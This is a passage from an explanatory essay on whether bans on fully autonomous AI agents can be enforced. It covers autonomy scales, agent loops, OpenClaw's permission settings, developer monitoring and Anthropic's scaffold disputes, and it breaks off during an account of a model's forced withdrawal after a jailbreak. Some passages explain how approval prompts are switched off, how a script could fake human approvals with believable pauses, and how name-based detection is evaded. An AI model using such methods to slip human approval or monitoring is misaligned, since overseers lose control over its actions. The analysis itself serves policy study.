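# Can Fully Autonomous AI Agents Be Banned When Anyone Can Build One?

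## What would a ban on fully autonomous AI agents forbid?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, through other software, to reach a goal. Companies sell agents that write code, answer customers and handle office paperwork. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Many agents wait for a person's approval before taking any important action. Others run on their own for hours or days, and some researchers think nobody should build the most independent kind. Whether a government could enforce a ban on such agents depends first on what the ban would forbid, and experts use "fully autonomous" to mean at least two different things.

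### The parts of an agent

A six-person firm that repairs kitchen equipment might want software to handle its inbox, where suppliers send invoices and customers ask about late orders. The software is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The model cannot open the inbox or pay anyone by itself. It needs tools, which are pieces of software it can call: one reads new messages, another sends replies, and a third enters payments at the firm's bank.

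An ordinary program, the scaffold, joins the model to the tools. When an invoice for £840 arrives, the scaffold passes the text to the model along with a list of the tools. The model's output names a tool and the details to use, say a search for the matching order. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to a stored record and puts the whole record to the model again. This time the output is an instruction to pay. The scaffold can now send the payment, or it can show the bookkeeper a button and wait. Which of these happens depends on how somebody wrote the scaffold, and the model can be the same in both cases. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a slightly wider usage, in which "scaffolding" includes the tools.)

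This small system involves several parties. The developer is the company or group that trained the model. The scaffold author may be a software company, a volunteer or someone at the firm. The firm is the deployer because it starts the agent and the agent acts on its behalf.

The firm may use a closed model, which runs only on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, so every step of the agent's work sends a request to those servers. Or it may use an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as a model whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) can be downloaded, used and modified by anyone on the internet without restriction. The firm could then run the model on its own hardware, where the developer couldn't see what it was doing.

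### The proposal of February 2025

The best-known case for a ban comes from four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for using them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines such agents as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". It is a position paper, not a draft law, and names no regulator or penalty. It does call for a common set of autonomy levels, technical and policy measures that keep people in control, and ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

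The argument is based on a five-level scale. Each level gives the model more influence over what the surrounding program does, and a line of simplified code illustrates it. The last column of the table below applies each level to the repair firm.

| Rung | What the model determines | Illustrative code | At the repair firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | The program displays a summary of each invoice |
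| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | The program files a message under "invoice" or "customer" |
| Tool call | How a function runs | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | The model selects the payment tool and fills in supplier and amount |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | The agent finds the order, queries a wrong price with the supplier, reads the answer and pays |
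| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | The agent writes and runs a new program that reconciles a year of invoices with the bank statements |

People have less control at each higher level. With a router, people have written everything the program can do, and the model affects only when it happens. At the fourth level, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. Mitchell and colleagues judge that at the fifth level the system alone has control.

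The paper favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, because it finds that risks to people grow as users give up more of it. Errors compound over a chain of steps, and actions that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. The fifth rung adds a security problem. On the first four, developers control the code that an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that creates and runs new code can open breaches that no developer foresaw. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and only human cross-checking exposed the error. It acknowledges opponents who expect fully autonomous systems to advance the study of intelligence or to offset human mistakes.

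### New code, or nobody watching

The description of the fifth rung does not mention a person who watches or approves. An agent belongs there if the program creates and runs new code, which is a common feature. Mitchell and colleagues adapted their scale from one that their own company, Hugging Face, publishes with smolagents, a software library for building agents. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* labels the corresponding top row "Code Agents". The library supplies these as a standard type. According to Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, the model writes each action as a snippet of Python, which runs either on the user's machine or in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer.

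By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, says that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation". Both accounts can be true only if they describe different things. A statute that used the term "fully autonomous agents" without defining it might ban a product that anyone can download, or it might ban nothing that exists.

The wording of a ban would determine which of two versions of the repair firm's agent it forbids. The first writes a short program whenever it meets an unfamiliar invoice format, and the bookkeeper reads and approves each program before it runs. The second has five fixed tools and cannot write code, but it pays suppliers overnight with no one supervising it. The table's wording puts the first on the top rung and the second on the fourth. A ban on the top rung would therefore forbid only the supervised agent, while a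 rule against acting without human approval would forbid only the unsupervised one.

A defender of the scale could argue that the first agent is not fully autonomous because the bookkeeper's approval is a "predefined constraint". That is a fair reading of the definition in the text, although the table omits the phrase. But this defense doesn't address the second agent, which still pays bills with nobody watching.

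The evidence an inspector needs also depends on which meaning of full autonomy the ban uses. An inspector can find out whether an agent can create and run code by examining its scaffold, and the finding holds until the software changes. To find out whether a person approves the agent's actions, the inspector needs records of who approved what and when. The same software might be lawful while the bookkeeper is at her desk to approve its actions but unlawful if it keeps running after she leaves. Full autonomy in this second sense, where an agent needs no human approval before it acts, is harder to police, and any deployer can bring it about by removing the approval step.

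### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the person and not from the program. In this essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University they treat autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. They argue that this is a decision separate from capability, meaning how well the agent performs. To make the point they hold everything else still. Their example agent has one model, one computer, one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and the same tools throughout, which include running code. Only the user's role changes, over five levels:

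- As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. The bookkeeper handles the invoices and asks for a draft reply now and then.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any task.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The bookkeeper can ask for changes but may have no means of editing the agent's work directly.
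- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires consent, such as a payment above £500.
- As an *observer*, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

An agent of this kind has code execution among its tools at every level, so it could be at the top of the Mitchell scale whatever role its user plays. The two schemes measure different properties, so neither can replace the other.

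The Feng levels fit a ban on unattended agents better, but a legislator would have to specify that the "user" must be a person. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so a second agent that approved the first one's payments would count as an approver under their definition, even with no human involved.

How to measure autonomy is also unsettled. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) found that the field had no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy. More than a year later, *Defining AI Agents* still described most evaluations of autonomy as relying on capability benchmarks, which show how well an agent does a task but reveal little about whether anyone supervises it. Some newer work separates the two. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent's inherent capability on one scale and the autonomy an organisation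 allows it on another. The capability rating informs the autonomy rating but doesn't determine it.

Feng and colleagues propose applying their levels through autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The agent's builder submits a working copy to an independent body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The builder also submits an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The independent body runs its own private tests and, if the results support the case, issues the certificate, which other developers and agents can read. If the agent's tools or environment change, the builder must apply for renewal.

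This would only partly work for the repair firm. Suppose a software company sells it an agent certified at the approver level. If the firm later connects a new payment tool, the certificate no longer covers everything the agent can do. The certificate is also wrong if someone at the firm writes a few lines of code that press the approval button automatically, but the body that issued it tested a different set-up and has no reason to check again. A certificate constrains agents only where someone with power over them, such as a bank, refuses agents without one.

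### What enforcement requires

Any ban needs an act the law can name, someone who can see the act, someone a court or regulator can punish for it, and few easy substitutes. The last three requirements draw on *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American lawmakers on where to intervene in the AI industry.

A rule that requires human approval must also specify how much approval is enough. The bookkeeper might click once for each payment, or once on Monday for the whole week. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", in which users who have stopped paying attention approve whatever appears on the screen. A firm whose staff did this would still comply with a rule that required only a click.

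Curl and Rozenshtein consider it fairly easy to verify that a chip shipment crossed a border, and much harder to verify that a company's internal practices match its public promises. Human supervision is also hard to verify, because the supplier who receives £840 sees the same transfer whether or not the bookkeeper was awake. When regulators cannot observe compliance directly, they depend on audits, investigations and whistleblowers, which cost more and detect fewer violations. Higher fines do little to make up for this because, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity.

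Punishment requires an identifiable defendant within reach of the courts, and an agency with the legal authority, expertise and budget to pursue one. An agent cannot pay a fine, so the defendant has to be a person or company behind it. The European think tank interface describes a "many hands" problem, in which different parties develop, integrate and deploy an agent and each can blame the others. Legislatures can settle such disputes by statute. The think tank cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

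Even if everyone bound by a rule obeys it, the activity can continue undiminished through substitutes. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that if entering a market is cheap, rules that bind only the established firms may shift business to less scrupulous ones. If one developer refused to serve unattended agents, the repair firm could try another developer, a foreign host or an open-weight model.

### Three possible targets

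Developers, deployers and infrastructure providers each meet some of these conditions. The argument for acting on developers is that only a few are important. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: GPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. They chose those agents for their prominence, however, so the count is weak evidence about agents that people assemble for themselves. A developer that serves a closed model from its own servers receives every request an agent sends to it, but it did not write the firm's scaffold and cannot see whether the bookkeeper is at her desk. If a licensed host runs the model, the host receives the requests instead.

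Deployers do know, since they decide whether anyone supervises. A duty on them comes closest to the conduct that a ban aims at. They are also by far the most numerous of the three, and range from banks with compliance departments to a hobbyist with a laptop. (The word has a different sense in Curl and Rozenshtein, where an "application deployer" is the company that turns a model into a product, and the repair firm would be an "end user".)

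Infrastructure providers are the businesses whose services an agent needs in order to run or act, such as cloud hosts, payment networks and identity services. They are appealing targets for regulation because some are chokepoints, services that many agents must use and few firms control. A rule on those firms could reach agents whose deployers are unknown to regulators. Many of the firms already verify their customers or keep detailed records for other reasons. But they often can't reliably tell whether a person or an agent is behind a transaction, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe of online platforms, and a ban on full autonomy would also require them to tell a supervised agent from an unsupervised one.

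## How little does it take to run a language model unattended?

Anyone who has a coding agent on their computer can leave it working all night by typing one line. Free software lets people do the same with agents that read email and send messages. A ban on full autonomy would have to reach these users as well as the companies that sell agents. How hard that is depends partly on how much skill, money and equipment it takes to run an unattended loop, a scaffold that keeps starting new steps without anyone approving or watching them.

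### The loop inside an agent

The core of a scaffold fits in a few lines, here in simplified form:

```
record = instructions + list of tools
repeat:
    reply = model(record)
    if reply contains no action: stop
    result = run(action in reply)
    record = record + reply + result
```

The repair firm's invoice agent went through this cycle twice, once to find the matching order and once to pay. The model keeps nothing between requests, so it needs the record to continue. The cycle ends when a reply contains an answer and no further action.

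Commercial products use the same cycle. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the research group METR, compares those two coding agents with the plain scaffolds the group uses to test models. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. OpenAI's Codex is a similar loop with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also built around a simple loop, but it can start helper agents to search or plan.

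The six lines above do not involve a person. A scaffold author who wants a person to approve each action has to add that step just before the line that runs the action, so the unattended version is shorter.

In the spring of 2023, Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal the user typed in. AutoGPT asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on "continuous mode". It often repeated the same steps because the models of the time lost track of long tasks.

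### One line from July 2025

A coding agent stops when the model's reply contains no further action, even if much of a large job remains. Somebody then has to start it again. The software developer Geoffrey Huntley automated the restart in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (2025), a blog post named after a character in *The Simpsons*:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This is a command for Bash, a standard program for typing instructions to Linux and Mac computers. Its parts work as follows:

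- `while … do … done` repeats whatever stands between `do` and `done` for as long as a condition holds.
- `:` is the condition. It is a command that does nothing and always succeeds, so the repetition never ends by itself.
- `cat PROMPT.md` reads out a text file in which the user has written instructions.
- `|` passes that text to the next program.
- `claude-code` starts Claude Code with the text as its prompt. (This is Huntley's own shorthand, and the official command is `claude`.)
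- The semicolons separate one command from the next.

The line runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, Claude Code takes actions and receives their results until it finishes, and Bash then restarts it with the same instructions. Each new run starts with no record of earlier runs, so anything that has to last must be saved in files. Huntley instructs the agent to read a to-do list, choose the most important item, do it, test it and update the list.

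He insists on one item per run. The model he used could take in about 170,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and its work got worse as the record filled up. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, considers these small, separate pieces of work more important to the technique than the endless running.

Almost nothing in the line is specific to Anthropic. The first published version started Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. According to Huntley, any tool that does not cap usage will work. A user whose agent stopped working this way could switch to another by changing one word.

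Besides the line, running a coding agent unattended takes one permission setting. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists several modes for Claude Code, from one in which the user reviews every action to one named `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic points out that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so writing "don't ask me" in the prompt changes nothing. An overnight loop would stall at the first request for approval, so its user has to switch the requests off. When Anthropic released its own plugin for Huntley's technique in December 2025, Dex found that it kept failing without the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

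Huntley's loop built a programming language called CURSED, with a working compiler, and Dex describes an experiment in which a looped agent produced six code repositories overnight. These accounts come from enthusiasts rather than controlled trials, but they show that the loop can keep working for hours on something substantial.

### OpenClaw

Huntley's loop works on one project until somebody stops it. OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold for an agent that stays on permanently and handles whatever its owner needs. Peter Steinberger published it as Clawdbot in November 2025 and later renamed it twice, as United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* recounts. The first version took about an hour to write, according to ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a newsletter article.

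OpenClaw's central component is the Gateway, a program that runs in the background as long as the computer is on. It receives the owner's messages from WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and similar services, passes them to the agent and returns the replies. The owner chooses the model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and models running on the owner's hardware as interchangeable.

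The agent also acts when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the current design, in which first setup creates one scheduled job, the "Proactive check". The job runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies a different interval. Each time, the Gateway waits until the agent is idle and then prompts it to look for anything that needs attention. If the agent has nothing to report, it returns `NO_REPLY` and the owner receives no message.

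The agent can follow a short checklist of things to look at, such as urgent email or stalled work. Until the design changed in 2026, the checklist was a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. It is now a private note, the "scratch", which is stored with the job in OpenClaw's database and which the agent can rewrite. The Gateway skips the check if the owner has deliberately left the note empty, but still runs it if there is no note.

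Owners can add as many other jobs as they like. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes jobs that run on a schedule and others that start when an email arrives or another program sends a signal. O'Reilly's example is an agent that checks email at six every morning, drafts a reply before its owner wakes up and can also send it. The scheduler is part of the Gateway, not the model, and the jobs survive a restart.

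Memory works much as it does in Huntley's loop. The agent starts each session fresh and reads files it wrote in earlier ones. *OpenClaw*, a newsletter profile of the project, quotes what Steinberger's agent wrote about itself: "I wrote this, but I won't remember writing it."

OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* defines an "unattended run contract" for scheduled jobs that run in their own session. In it, the developers tell the agent that "no one is present to clarify or approve", so it must deliver a finished result rather than a plan or a question. The agent is fully autonomous in the sense that it acts without human approval, and the manual presents this as an ordinary feature.

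*OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By September 2026, about 389,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, it, according to *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (ClawBeat, 2026). Summify's summary of a talk by Steinberger mentions nearly 3,000 contributors and a peak of 4.7 million downloads in a week.

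Stars and downloads don't show how many agents are running, since people star projects they never install and one user may download many updates. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that interest has also fallen a long way since March 2026. Some model developers and the Chinese authorities have restricted OpenClaw's use.

A ban on OpenClaw alone would achieve little, because its design is easy to copy. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has a background gateway, scheduled jobs and links to messaging apps. It also has a command that repeats an instruction at any interval of one minute or more. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* credits a third project, Prime-Agent, for the idea. Hermes Agent went from about 6,000 stars to 243,000 in six months. Another tool, Clawdapus, can start an agent on any of seven such programs,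 including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. The user chooses the program by changing one word in a settings file.

### A month of checks

OpenClaw is free, but using a model usually isn't. Model developers charge by the token, and every check sends the model a record to read. According to OpenClaw's documentation of April 2026, a check used about 100,000 tokens if it included the full history of a long conversation, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it started in a fresh session. A check every 30 minutes makes 48 a day. Prices vary widely between models, so the table calculates the bill at two round prices, $1 and $5 per million tokens.

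| | Light user: fresh session each time | Heavy user: full history each time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per check | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Checks per day | 48 | 48 |
| Tokens in 30 days | 7.2 million | 144 million |
| Cost at $1 per million | $7.20 | $144 |
| Cost at $5 per million | $36 | $720 |

These estimates are rough. The cost could be higher because they leave out the work that a check leads to, and a check in which the agent uses several tools sends the record several times. It could also be lower because many developers charge less for text the model has recently read, and the Gateway skips or delays some checks.

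Users' complaints fit the right-hand column better. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), another AI-generated summary, describes a "token tax" from background loops that made monthly costs prohibitive, often for jobs that a simple script could do. It gives no dollar amounts. The standard check runs in the agent's main conversation, so if an owner chats with the agent a lot and doesn't change the settings, costs move towards the higher figure.

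Owners can easily reduce what they pay for inference. OpenClaw recommends using a lighter model for routine jobs, and an owner who runs an open-weight model at home pays for electricity but not for tokens. The price of inference therefore does not stop ordinary people from running unattended agents.

### What an elaborate scaffold adds

If agents needed a sophisticated scaffold to be useful, regulators could focus on the few organisations able to build one. Researchers have tested whether agents need one mainly by running the same model in different scaffolds on benchmarks of real programming problems.

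*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger comparisons, compares three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 problems. The simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has a single tool, which runs typed commands and stops any that take more than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

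| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the problem. This result is weaker because scores so close to 100% leave little room for a scaffold to help. But the pattern was similar on the 51 hardest problems, where Kimi K3 solved 45 with mini-swe-agent, 41 with Pi and 45 with OpenCode. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, was more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, and one of the richer scaffolds made it perform worse.

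Scaffolds affected token use more than success rates. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved problem in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 needed at least 3.5 million in all three scaffolds, so two solved problems use about as many tokens as the light user's month of checks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a similar contrast: success rates were within 8 percentage points of each other, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

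Other comparisons also found little benefit from more elaborate scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that with Claude Opus 4.5 the mini version, about 100 lines of Python, solved 76.8% of problems, while the far more elaborate OpenHands solved 77.6%. METR measured the length of task that models can complete, and redrew its sample of tasks many times to estimate how reliable the results were. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the redraws, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold in 14.5%. Neither commercial scaffold showed a clear advantage in these tests, which ran without any human input. METR notes that people mostly use the two products interactively and check in on the work.

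A more complex scaffold also tends to help less as models improve. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the full SWE-agent scored 9.6 points higher than the mini version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.1 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. The benefit does not shrink steadily in every model family, and some weak models could not make good use of a complex scaffold.

But substantial evidence suggests that the choice of scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, cites a benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of problems in one scaffold and 34% in another. For o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the gap was nearly 48 points. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the researcher Starace found differences of up to 28 points, according to *Mingbird* (2026). However, the first comparison set a scaffold designed for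 programming against a general-purpose one. It is good evidence that a badly matched scaffold can greatly reduce a capable model's performance, but weaker evidence that a good scaffold must be elaborate.

*SpatialBench* (2025) gives stronger evidence that the scaffold matters. Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% on biological data analysis in a lightly modified minimal scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold built for such work. This may not hold in every specialist field. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) found that on every engineering simulation benchmark it used, at least one off-the-shelf coding agent equalled or beat the specialised system. However, the specialised systems' scores come from their original papers, so the coding agents may have done well partly because they ran newer models.

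A strong model run by about a hundred lines of code can therefore do most of the programming that an expensive product can, though the same isn't true in every field. Rules on the makers of elaborate scaffolds would still affect specialist agents. They would barely hinder someone who wants an agent to write code, and no rule could realistically suppress a program this short.

### Cheap to start, expensive to rely on

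It is easy to start a loop but hard to get dependable work out of it. Huntley warns that users will sometimes wake up to a code base that does not compile, and must then decide whether to rescue it or discard the night's work. He took a month to notice that his specification for CURSED defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways. His is the best-known unattended loop, yet he watched its output for recurring mistakes and deleted its to-do list several times. Dex used one loop to write the specifications for a personal productivity app and another to build it, without reading the specifications or the code. The resulting app was useless.

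A failed run can also cost more than a successful one, because it can produce more text. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful run with the same model and scaffold. The failing agents kept going when a person at the screen might have stopped them.

An agent that handles invoices also needs the password to the inbox and access to the bank account. Its mistakes can affect both, and any outsider who takes control of it gets the same access. The October ClawBeat summary refers to more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations that were reachable from the internet and had a flaw that let strangers run commands on them. Credentials are also the only part of the setup that the deployer cannot create, because the bank and the email provider issue them and can withdraw them.

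Software that runs all the time needs upkeep too. After one OpenClaw upgrade, agents that shared a Gateway could read each other's conversations, including those of other users, unless the owner had restricted this in the settings. OpenClaw told owners to review those settings before upgrading. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes volunteers struggling to turn a hackers' project into something companies can depend on.

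These costs restrain some deployers, but not necessarily the ones a ban is mainly meant to stop. A firm that must pay the right supplier the right amount has good reason to buy a supported product and have someone watch it. A person who sends ten thousand fraudulent messages needs only a few to work, and the victims suffer the consequences of the errors.

### One program, supervised or unattended

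In OpenClaw, the owner can turn the approval step on or off at any time. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for commands that an agent tries to run on its owner's computer. `deny` blocks all commands, and `allowlist` runs only those on a list. `ask` also runs listed commands but refers any others to a person, while `auto` refers them to a second model, which can approve them, refuse them or pass them on to a person. `full` runs everything without the usual prompts.

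OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists `full` as the default for commands on the owner's own machine. When the developers introduced `auto`, they wrote in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* that they were "not changing the default today". So an owner who installs the program and leaves the settings alone has an agent that runs commands without approval. If a law required human approval, the owner could comply by changing one word, then change it back after an inspection. Owners can also request the no-prompt policy for a single message. The owner controls the database that holds the settings, so finding `ask` there during an inspection reveals little about which setting the agent used before.

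Some settings are also hard to classify. Under `allowlist`, an agent can work all night with nobody present, but it can only run commands that a person chose beforehand. Under `auto`, a model gives most of the approvals.

A deployer who keeps the `ask` setting can still supervise nothing. When a scheduled job needs approval, the owner can answer "Always allow", and later runs go ahead without asking. The saved approval can include the command, where the approval came from and when the agent last used it, but it has no field for whether anybody read the request. If the bookkeeper at the repair firm studies a command for five minutes before approving it, and her colleague taps the same button without looking, OpenClaw stores the same entry for both.

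More detailed records would help a little. An inspector might be suspicious of four hundred approvals, each given within a second of the request, or of approvals given at three in the morning at a firm that closes at five. But the deployer keeps those records, and a short script could approve each request after a believable pause. To prove that nobody was supervising the agent, the inspector would need evidence from outside the software, such as staff rotas, door logs or an employee's testimony.

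## Can the companies that build models stop others running them unattended?

A developer that serves a closed model from its own servers can keep a record of an agent's requests that the deployer cannot edit, and can refuse further requests. An inspector at the deployer's office lacks this power over unattended agents. But developers have less control over the approval step, because it is in the scaffold, which usually runs on somebody else's computer.

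### Six measures and what they reveal

A developer can set terms of use, monitor traffic, charge extra for automated use or block it, train the model to refuse some requests, suspend accounts, or withdraw a model. The table shows how these measures would apply to the repair firm, whose agent pays suppliers overnight.

| Measure | What the developer has to go on | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
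| Terms of use | The firm's acceptance of the terms | Whether the firm follows them |
| Monitoring | The text, timing and account of each request | Whether the bookkeeper approved a payment before the scaffold made it |
| Pricing and blocking | The tokens used, the type of login and signs of which scaffold sent the request | Whether anyone supervises that scaffold |
| Refusals | The record the scaffold sends | Whether a line in it such as "the bookkeeper approved this" is true |
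| Suspension | The account holder's details | Whether the firm has an account elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | It needs no information about the firm | Which agents had a supervisor, since all of them stop |

The scaffold sends the whole record with each request, so a developer could search it for OpenClaw's notice telling the model that nobody is present to approve actions. This would find some unattended agents until their owners reworded the notice. Timing is a weaker clue, because supervised agents also run searches and open files without asking, and a script can imitate a person's pauses.

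In a study of how people use agents, Anthropic examined individual tool calls on its public API, the interface customers' programs use to send requests to its models. It did not try to infer how customers had built their agents, and it could not reconstruct how single actions combined into longer sequences, though it could link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its own product. These limits come partly from the method Anthropic chose, and an investigation of one suspicious account could go deeper. For Fable 5, a powerful model released in June 2026, the company requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But even a complete archive of requests would not include the bookkeeper's click, which happens at the firm between requests.

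Refusals have the same gap. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and replies and block those that look like dangerous hacking. These can work because the text of such a request often reveals its purpose, but a request to pay an £840 invoice reads the same whether or not anyone is supervising. A developer could train its model to stop and ask before every payment, but the firm's scaffold could answer "yes" automatically.

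Today's contracts govern which login a program uses and who pays, and leave supervision to the customer. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, subscription logins are for ordinary use of the company's own applications, while firms that build products on Claude should use API keys, which are billed by the token. Anthropic may enforce these rules without notice.

### Anthropic and the outside scaffolds

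Anthropic has repeatedly tried to control how outside scaffolds use its models, mainly to limit its costs. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, up to $200 in early 2026, and an agent that runs all night can use far more computing than that fee buys. Some tools, including OpenCode, logged in with a user's subscription and identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that Anthropic began blocking these tools in January 2026. Its filters also banned some accounts by mistake. OpenCode responded with a $200 plan that reportedly used a business API instead, and arranged with OpenAI for users to use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode.

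On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools. The change took effect that weekend. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that people could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid for what they used. Cherny gave capacity as the reason and wrote that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

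The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the cost of running one OpenClaw agent autonomously for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000, based on API prices. This is far more than routine half-hourly checks cost, because the agent is browsing, writing code and answering messages. Some users reported that their costs had risen 10 to 50 times. Peter Steinberger, who had moved to OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. He also noted that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*.

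In May Anthropic announced that it would bring back support for outside tools, but would cover their use with a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor, said the credit was $20, $100 or $200 depending on the plan, after which customers would pay API prices. Customers reacted badly, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that some said they were switching to Codex, which OpenAI was offering free to new business customers for two months.

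The credit never started, because Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to take effect. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits, an arrangement the April change had ended.

Anthropic wanted to save computing capacity and was willing to sell the same agents as many tokens as they could pay for. We can therefore learn little from the dispute about how well a determined ban would work, but it is good evidence that a developer can distinguish much of an outside scaffold's traffic from its own and change the terms for every subscriber within days.

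But the detection was crude. A blog post by MindStudio, a software vendor, describes a bug that made Claude Code treat people as users of a rival scaffold because a file was named `hermes.md`, or because they had saved data that mentioned OpenClaw. An Anthropic employee confirmed a fault in "third-party harness detection". A filter that matches names will flag some customers who aren't using a rival scaffold, and people who are can avoid it by changing the name.

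Users could also switch to another company's model. OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, the project's guide to using Claude, lists subscriptions from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI as alternatives. A law that bound every American developer would make switching from Claude to OpenAI's Codex pointless, but the other three companies are Chinese, and the law would have to reach them too.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

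Withdrawing a model is the most drastic measure, and in June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to take it. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such use, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations.

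Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about it on Thursday, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. Friday 12 June went as follows, in Eastern time:

- **1 p.m.** The government telephoned and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
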